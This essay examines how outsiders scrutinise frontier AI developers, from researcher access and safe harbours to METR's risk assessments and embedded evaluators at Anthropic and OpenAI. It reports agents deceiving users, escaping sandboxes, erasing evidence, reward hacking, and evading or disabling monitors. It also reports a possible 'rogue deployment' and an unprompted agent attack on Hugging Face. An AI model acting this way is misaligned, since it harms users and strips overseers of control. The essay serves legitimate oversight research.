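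They proposed that developers let universities, government bodies or civil society groups approve their own researchers. Each organisation would answer for any misuse traced to its access keys. Meta had already used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) likewise suggested accrediting outside researchers and giving them a dedicated research API, which a third party could run. Either arrangement would still fail if the developer worked with only a few intermediaries or excluded the more critical ones.

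Most programmes of this kind have covered released models, but developers could extend them to unreleased ones. Doing so would widen the range of questions asked about those models. Anderljung and colleagues note that users discovered many past capabilities only after release, by finding better prompts or connecting a model to other software. Researchers with different specialities might make some of those discoveries earlier, but they would not use the model as a lonely teenager or a small business owner would. The rules on publication are also often unclear. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers did not know whether they could publish their methods or even their findings, and that some shared results only with close contacts.

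### Bug bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty pays for results, so it can attract people a company would not have thought to invite, but it also narrows what they look for. In early 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues, several developers' bounties and legal protections mainly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, and generally excluded jailbreaks and harmful outputs. Anthropic's newer bounty for its biological and chemical filters fills part of that gap, though it did not cover Mythos Preview. Participants in such schemes usually have to keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. A bounty also needs a clear definition of success, which would be hard to write for a problem such as a model becoming too agreeable.

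Other researchers test models without an invitation and risk losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its pictures copied existing works.

The proposed remedy combines a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, the developer promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. In the United States, it would waive claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. Under the technical one, it promises not to penalise these researchers' accounts, to let them appeal mistaken suspensions, and not to restrict research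 because it conflicts with the company's interests. Under the proposal, the developer could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time. Neither promise protects researchers from criminal charges.

This kind of protection covers anyone who follows the rules and lets them publish after the agreed delay, which in principle makes it the most open of the four substitutes. But Longpre and colleagues designed it for publicly released systems, and a promise not to sue doesn't help someone who can't access the model. For unreleased models, developers would have to include the protection in the access agreement that vetted users sign. It would matter most to users who plan to publish unflattering findings.

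### Does wider access invite misuse and theft?

Developers' main objection is that each additional user could be an attacker or be careless with a password. For example, unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says they were a few members of a private Discord chat who got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and, according to Tech Brew (2026), had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

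The formula for rare failures also applies to leaks. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1% chance each year of letting an intruder in, the yearly chance of at least one breach would be about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. A circle large enough to find rare failures is therefore more likely to leak than a smaller one.

However, such a leak is less serious than theft of the weights. If outsiders use the model only through a controlled online service, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend, the developer can cut off an intruder and review their activity. This works only if the developer notices the intruder, and the Discord group reportedly kept its access for two weeks. Intruders could also use a model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic now requires members of its cyber programme to use multi-factor authentication and replace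 access keys at least every seven days, with background checks at the higher tiers.

Longpre and colleagues reply that attackers already ignore terms of service, so strict terms mostly deter honest researchers. This argument is persuasive for a public model, which attackers can already use, but much less so for one they can't reach. Keeping a model private may not deny attackers similar capabilities for long, though. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced cyber tools. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models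 with the guardrails removed.

The objection is strongest against giving many people a version with few safeguards, and most of the missing public would not need one. A developer could give thousands of varied users a safeguarded version and keep the unrestricted one for a small group of specialists. This would recover some of what ordinary use reveals at a lower risk of misuse, though a programme that large would also alert thieves to the model's existence. Even then, users would see the model only in their own work, and not while it trains its successors or acts with the permissions it has inside the developer, where Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared.

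## What does an assessment of a whole company's internal AI use add?

A pre-release test shows how one model behaved during evaluation. The danger from internal use also depends on which models a company's staff run, what those models can access, and whether anyone monitors them. The same model could be fairly safe at a developer that monitors it closely and dangerous at one that doesn't. A company-wide assessment covers all of this, and evaluators repeat it at intervals instead of waiting for a launch.

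METR has gathered its own evidence at four companies and has reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself.

### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR chose not to tie the assessment to any release. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview during that period, and an assessment timed to a launch would have missed those first weeks of use.

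Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Finally, METR wrote a public report on all four companies.

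METR didn't need the companies' approval to release the public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits after their comments. This was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements, but it didn't become standard. A month after the report came out, METR published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve.

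### Means, motive and opportunity

METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, whereas ordinary capability tests deal only with means. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards.

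METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives more detail on the evidence. To judge the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, including four of its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks.

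They did best on tasks where progress was easy to check, such as finding software flaws or making code run faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An agent would need those skills to keep a rogue deployment running while a company was trying to shut it down, so this weakness is more informative about the risk than an average score.

METR also gave weight to "noteworthy absences of evidence", meaning things that people would probably have noticed if agents had been more capable. These absences are weaker evidence when a model is used only inside its developer, because fewer people could notice such things.

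To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards and the companies' private reports, along with cases of cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or taking resources it wasn't meant to have. Deceptiveness covers steps to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

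This is mixed evidence of a motive for rogue deployment. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its work isn't plotting against its developer, but it might still start a rogue deployment for the same reason, by running extra copies of itself on computers it has no permission to use and hiding them.

METR put little weight on benchmarks of how models are inclined to behave or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, both of which evaluation awareness can distort. Incidents from real work are more trustworthy, but METR could learn of an unpublished one only if a company had noticed it and chose to share it.

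On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is likely to work. The strongest evidence was architectural, as none of the companies' most capable models could reason through long chains of steps without writing them down. METR also measured how models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

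It also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Those statements don't cover accidents, such as the error that exposed Mythos Preview's chain of thought to reward code, so a company could make such a statement in good faith and still have the problem.

The monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic managed this with modest effort. METR thought it would be very hard for the models of the time, because they would have to plan the attempt in reasoning the monitors could read.

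METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. These conclusions are about what agents could have done and do not imply that any of them started a rogue deployment.

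The more comforting half of the conclusion depends on the company looking for problems. An investigation starts only when somebody suspects something, and weak monitoring makes suspicion less likely. METR also expected the conclusion to go out of date quickly, because it thought more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but a finding expected to be out of date within months needs updating more often.

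### What the companies could still withhold

METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn, and the public would have read an assessment of only the others. METR named four participants, but readers can't know whether any other company withdrew.

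The public report opens with a redaction statement, in which the evaluator states whether anyone removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and it called this a subjective judgement. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where. Readers can take METR's word that the evidence supported its conclusions, but they can't judge how strongly.

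METR also held back to protect its relationships with the companies, on which its work depends. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is good practice, but METR's decision not to invite comparisons between companies is a more serious limitation. Readers learn that monitoring systems varied in quality but get little help identifying which company has the poor ones, and no company comes under pressure to improve. METR stood by its conclusions despite these limits and called for clearer standards in future assessments for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

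### When the developer writes the report

Reviewing a company's own risk report takes less work than assessing four companies from scratch. The developer has to set out each claim in its argument, so critics can challenge them individually. However, the developer also chooses the argument and supplies most of the evidence.

Anthropic tried this in October 2025, as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, including sabotage of safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. They based their conclusion mainly on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable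 at highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the report's full text, the draft internal review and sample data from its alignment tests, and let METR interview key employees. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's review would depend on, but could not publish the answers. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

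METR then compared the full and public versions. It judged the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The public could not have checked either point. The only redactions that affected METR's assessment concerned how much Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed from earlier models. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added some description of this material to the public text.

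METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its chain of thought. METR thought this was unlikely and, given the model's limited ability, did not expect it to lead to significant sabotage risk. The exchange improved the report before anyone outside saw it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new.

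In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It worried that evaluation awareness had distorted Anthropic's alignment tests, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

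### The disagreement over automated research

By then Anthropic had a new safety policy. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company now plans a risk report every three to six months, but it promises only to "work towards" comprehensive public review by outsiders.

In one section of the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR replied that the report did not adequately support this claim.

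Much of the dispute concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's framing and thought it had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. When Anthropic summarized the results, it counted one missing response as negative. More seriously, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

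METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

So in both March and May, METR relied partly on the record of public use, which an internal-only model lacks. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 internal, METR would have had to base its May agreement largely on its own tests.

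It is hard to tell how much effect the May review had. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also assessed the text with the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and changes to the rules on redaction and review. These came after METR's criticism, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR caused them.

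### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which the company used internally and had not released. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the main changes. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also retroactively raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic disclosed the gap before METR had published any review of the report. A company that has to reassess itself every few months may find faults it missed at launch.

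METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made small changes to their wording and methodology but kept their conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Because the reviewers had no other source, their agreement shows that Anthropic's argument holds if its account of the facts is accurate. In October 2025, METR had been able to question employees and ask for more evidence.

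METR had far more information for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that study the most influential new evidence in the debate. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

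Within days, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that nobody could confidently conclude this given METR's findings. His criticism has force, though METR had said only that it was plausible a model had crossed the threshold, and it had reviewed July's models. Whoever was right, METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic did not change the company's next decision. A reviewer can tell the public that a threshold may be in the wrong place or that a company may have crossed it, but the company still decides what to do.

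The reviews also arrived late, the October one 97 days after the report's coverage date and the November one 113 days after. By November, according to Mowshowitz, METR's study of research speed already included an estimate for a "Model 4", so the public was reading a verdict on Model 2 after Anthropic had moved on to later models. Outsiders could shorten the delay by starting their review while the company is still writing, as METR did in 2025. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can also ask for an outside review, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

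### What the public gets back

Company-wide assessment adds the most information about things that release never revealed, such as how a developer monitors its agents and what it does to their reasoning in training. It is also a better source of information about internal incidents than a test of a single model, because METR could compare private reports from several companies. Its evidence about capability covers the strongest internal models, whether or not a company plans to sell them. But the public mostly sees only a judgement about the industry as a whole, so it is hard to tell what any one company's model can do.

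Repeating the assessment should give better information about the pace of progress, because one pilot can't show a trend. If METR asked the same questions every few months and published comparable answers, outsiders could follow the trend without waiting for product releases.

Staff don't represent public users well, since much of their work with these models is engineering and research. METR studied whether a company's monitoring could catch its own agents misbehaving, which provides little evidence about how well a model's safeguards would withstand outsiders trying to break them.

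Other researchers still can't check the findings, because they can examine METR's reasoning and any tests it has published but not the private reports or the removed details. METR itself had to take much of what the companies told it on trust. It could test a company's account of its monitors most directly where it had a researcher inside that company.

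## What do embedded evaluators see, and on whose terms?

METR's pilot included a researcher working inside Anthropic. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went much further, promising outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. He argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, he wrote, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted.

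The evaluators would check that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

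*El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (Infobae, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators at Anthropic would get desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would stay permanently, see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, and publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

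Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is only partly apt, since those supervisors answer to a regulator, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there at the company's invitation. Amodei did call on governments to require other frontier companies to host embedded evaluators too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. His reply was brief, and people have since argued about what he promised.

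### Anthropic's first appointment

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the lead role to Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's work includes testing models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment and checking their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

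Outside evaluators already do most of this remotely, but Faculty's staff could also observe a model during training, follow Anthropic's decisions about building and deploying it, and talk to employees directly. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, though that knowledge seems more relevant to released models than to agents that help train their successors.

When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said many details were still being worked out and acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expected to name other evaluators within weeks and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture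 for in-house AI safety evaluation* adds that Anthropic was in talks with METR about METR joining parts of the programme using its own funding. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers called in a public letter for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent".

### A three-week trial at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of embedded evaluation before Altman made his promise. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

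METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities that agents could have used to escape monitoring. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators with permanent access could have tested the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this arrangement. They had also agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they would not be free to disclose the redactions. Both said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

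Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit also had little time to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had too much material to read in that time, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one investigator described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

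### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI said in the announcement, as quoted by ITPro, that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

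The table draws on Transluce's own announcement and on the terms OpenAI and Apollo published, as quoted by Mowshowitz and the press. A dash means these accounts give no detail.

| Assessor | Duration | Staff | Question | Systems and records | Access to employees | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months | Six | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others who approach it | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
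| METR | — | — | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run | — | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Number —; OpenAI approves each person | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected researchers who can provide context | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redaction of non-public material; unredacted report to a board committee |
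| Goodfire | — | Interpretability researchers; number — | What do a model's internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI use this to correct faults? | Model internals during training runs, studied with Goodfire's own platform | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns, after redaction |

#### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has the most fully described task. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

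1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developer's intentions.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, because finding no attempts at subversion in tests or internal work is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. The first claim requires different evidence, such as the training data and OpenAI's record of how staff intervened during training. Apollo had argued that outsiders should assess this material.

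Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will describe Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if access is technically infeasible, or would create a security risk or expose intellectual property. If that stops Apollo from settling one of the four claims, readers should still learn that the claim remains open. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

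Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could check the monitoring records for the gap and publish it if it appears there. Otherwise, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

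Such remarks are worth checking, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody wrote down, which are the ones conversation is most useful for learning.

#### Transluce's assessment of OpenAI's tests

Transluce will mainly examine what OpenAI's alignment evaluations cover and how good they are. OpenAI runs these evaluations after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and uses the results to argue that the model is safe. Transluce can also run some of its own tests on the available models.

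According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may also contact the committee directly.

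The ban on publishing results is the most important term for models that never reach the public. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it will publish results only about released models. If Transluce found that the internal-only model deceived its users far more often than earlier models did, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report.

The board committee receives the complete, unredacted findings, which gives some protection against executives who might want to withhold a bad result. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so outsiders would have to trust it to act on what it read.

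The public may still learn something indirectly. If Transluce used a released model to show that one of OpenAI's tests misses a common kind of deception, readers could reasonably doubt reassuring results from the same test on an unreleased model. But they would not know how the unreleased model behaved.

#### METR and Goodfire

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing. It can search the records, study checkpoints and run experiments to bring out behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. The training run is probably a good place to look for reward hacks, but this scope excludes anything that went wrong in other training runs or in the everyday work of OpenAI's staff.

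Goodfire's assessment, by contrast, is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. This may well make the models safer, but it would do less for outsiders. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

### What METR had proposed

In October, a month before OpenAI announced its agreements, METR published its plan for working with developers, *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, which divides the work into three assessments.

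| Assessment | What METR would analyse | Closest equivalent in OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A developer's internal incidents, and whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment | METR's study of one training run; Apollo's first and third claims |
| Control | Whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them | A second METR assessment, of monitoring, agreed only provisionally; Apollo's fourth claim |
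| AI R&D acceleration | How much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the developer | None |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the alignment work it had agreed with METR was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. A survey could show whether a fault in one model also appears in others, and whether the incidents are getting worse. The study of a single run may explain one set of failures better, but it can't show either of these things.

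The control assessment is less settled. METR tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, and the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a broader exercise, but not yet on its scope. The scope matters because a monitor may work well in the system evaluators see while another group of agents runs without it.

None of the four pilots covers the third assessment, the one most relevant to Amodei's worry about AI building its successors. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that a developer can supply the necessary data. Without similar data from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether AI is speeding up research there too.

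According to Mother Jones, METR also asked for broader access. Ideally, evaluators would be able to use much the same code and infrastructure as a member of staff who works on the same kind of problem, such as the code for training models and the tools for running simulations. This standard is more practical than "employee-like access" because employees differ a great deal in what they can see. For example, a safety researcher may be able to open training logs that a salesperson can't. OpenAI instead ties each assessor's access to what it thinks the evaluation needs.

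### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics responded quickly to the November announcement. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She pointed out that none of the assessors can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. From her reading of the terms, only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

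Access to Slack matters because evaluators can request only the records they know about. An official report might record that a model passed its safety review, while Slack messages show that two engineers doubted the result and ran out of time to repeat the test. An evaluator who saw those messages would know which test to request. Interviews can serve the same purpose, and Von Arx said they help evaluators find their blind spots.

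The approval rule makes interviews less useful. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter someone who wants to raise a concern privately, even if OpenAI would have agreed to the conversation.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection was that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first role Amodei had given to embedded evaluators. Apollo could find that a model has no tendency to subvert its developer without learning whether the company completed the reviews it had promised. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's September pledge.

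Some former staff think OpenAI has abandoned the pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called it "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, he said, nobody had a good answer. Both men had a dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their main point. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

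OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop best practices. Assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

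Standards are indeed lacking, as Anthropic had also said in September. But they were also lacking when Altman made his promise, so their absence doesn't explain why the terms fall short of it. The claim that access will deepen has more support. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the alignment tests and information on how test results affect release decisions. They haven't finalised the details.

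CNA cites a Reuters report that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Internal messages contain plenty of such information, along with private matters about staff. A company could reduce the risk by letting evaluators search only certain channels on company devices, much as METR and Redwood read code during the summer trial.

The narrow scope is easier to defend than the limits on conversation. The experience of the Hugging Face investigators suggests that six people may learn more by spending four months on four claims than by looking into everything. But evaluators in a focused study still need to follow unexpected leads, and they need OpenAI's approval at several points where such leads might appear.

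Anthropic made a broader promise than OpenAI, but its evaluators have not yet described their conditions in as much detail as OpenAI's assessors, who have published their restrictions. Until they do, readers can't properly compare the two companies. It would also be unfair to assume that Anthropic has kept its pledge just because OpenAI's terms are disappointing.

### What presence adds to remote testing

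A developer could provide some of this material through a secure connection, letting evaluators test checkpoints, read chains of thought and search selected transcripts remotely. Working inside the company is most useful for examining live systems and talking to the people who run them.

This makes it the best voluntary mechanism so far for learning about training methods, agents' permissions and monitoring, which even a public release would not have revealed. An on-site evaluator can read the monitoring system's code, check whether the monitor is running and try to get past it, while a remote evaluator may receive a diagram of the system. METR's researcher did this on-site work at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood found faults at OpenAI in a similar way.

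Embedded evaluators can also recover some information about incidents. Apollo will see behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, and METR will look for failures the monitors missed. Employees may remember near misses that were never formally reported, and what the public learns about those depends largely on the rules for interviews and attestation.

Embedding helps less with measuring capabilities, because a remote evaluator with good access to an unreleased model can measure them too. The main advantage of embedding here is timing, since an evaluator already working inside the company can begin when a new checkpoint appears, without waiting for the developer to arrange a test. Evaluators who stay through several generations of models could also follow the pace of progress directly, including progress that never leads to a product.

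Embedded evaluators learn little about how a model behaves with ordinary users or how well it withstands attacks from the public, no matter how long they stay. Company-wide assessments have the same limitation.

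## Can evaluators be independent of the companies that admit them?

OpenAI chose its four embedded assessors, decided how long they would stay and has a say in what they publish. Anthropic chose Accenture. Evaluators in this position may report exactly what they find, but the public has to take that partly on trust. METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a sensible test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of its staff's possible conflicts. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes the test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) and suggests that much of the field fails it.

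### Selection and other business

A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick one it expects to be lenient, or one that hopes to sell it something else. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter published the day Anthropic named Accenture, tries to prevent this. Its signatories want no frontier company to own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with one. They say evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, so that no single choice of evaluator decides what the public hears.

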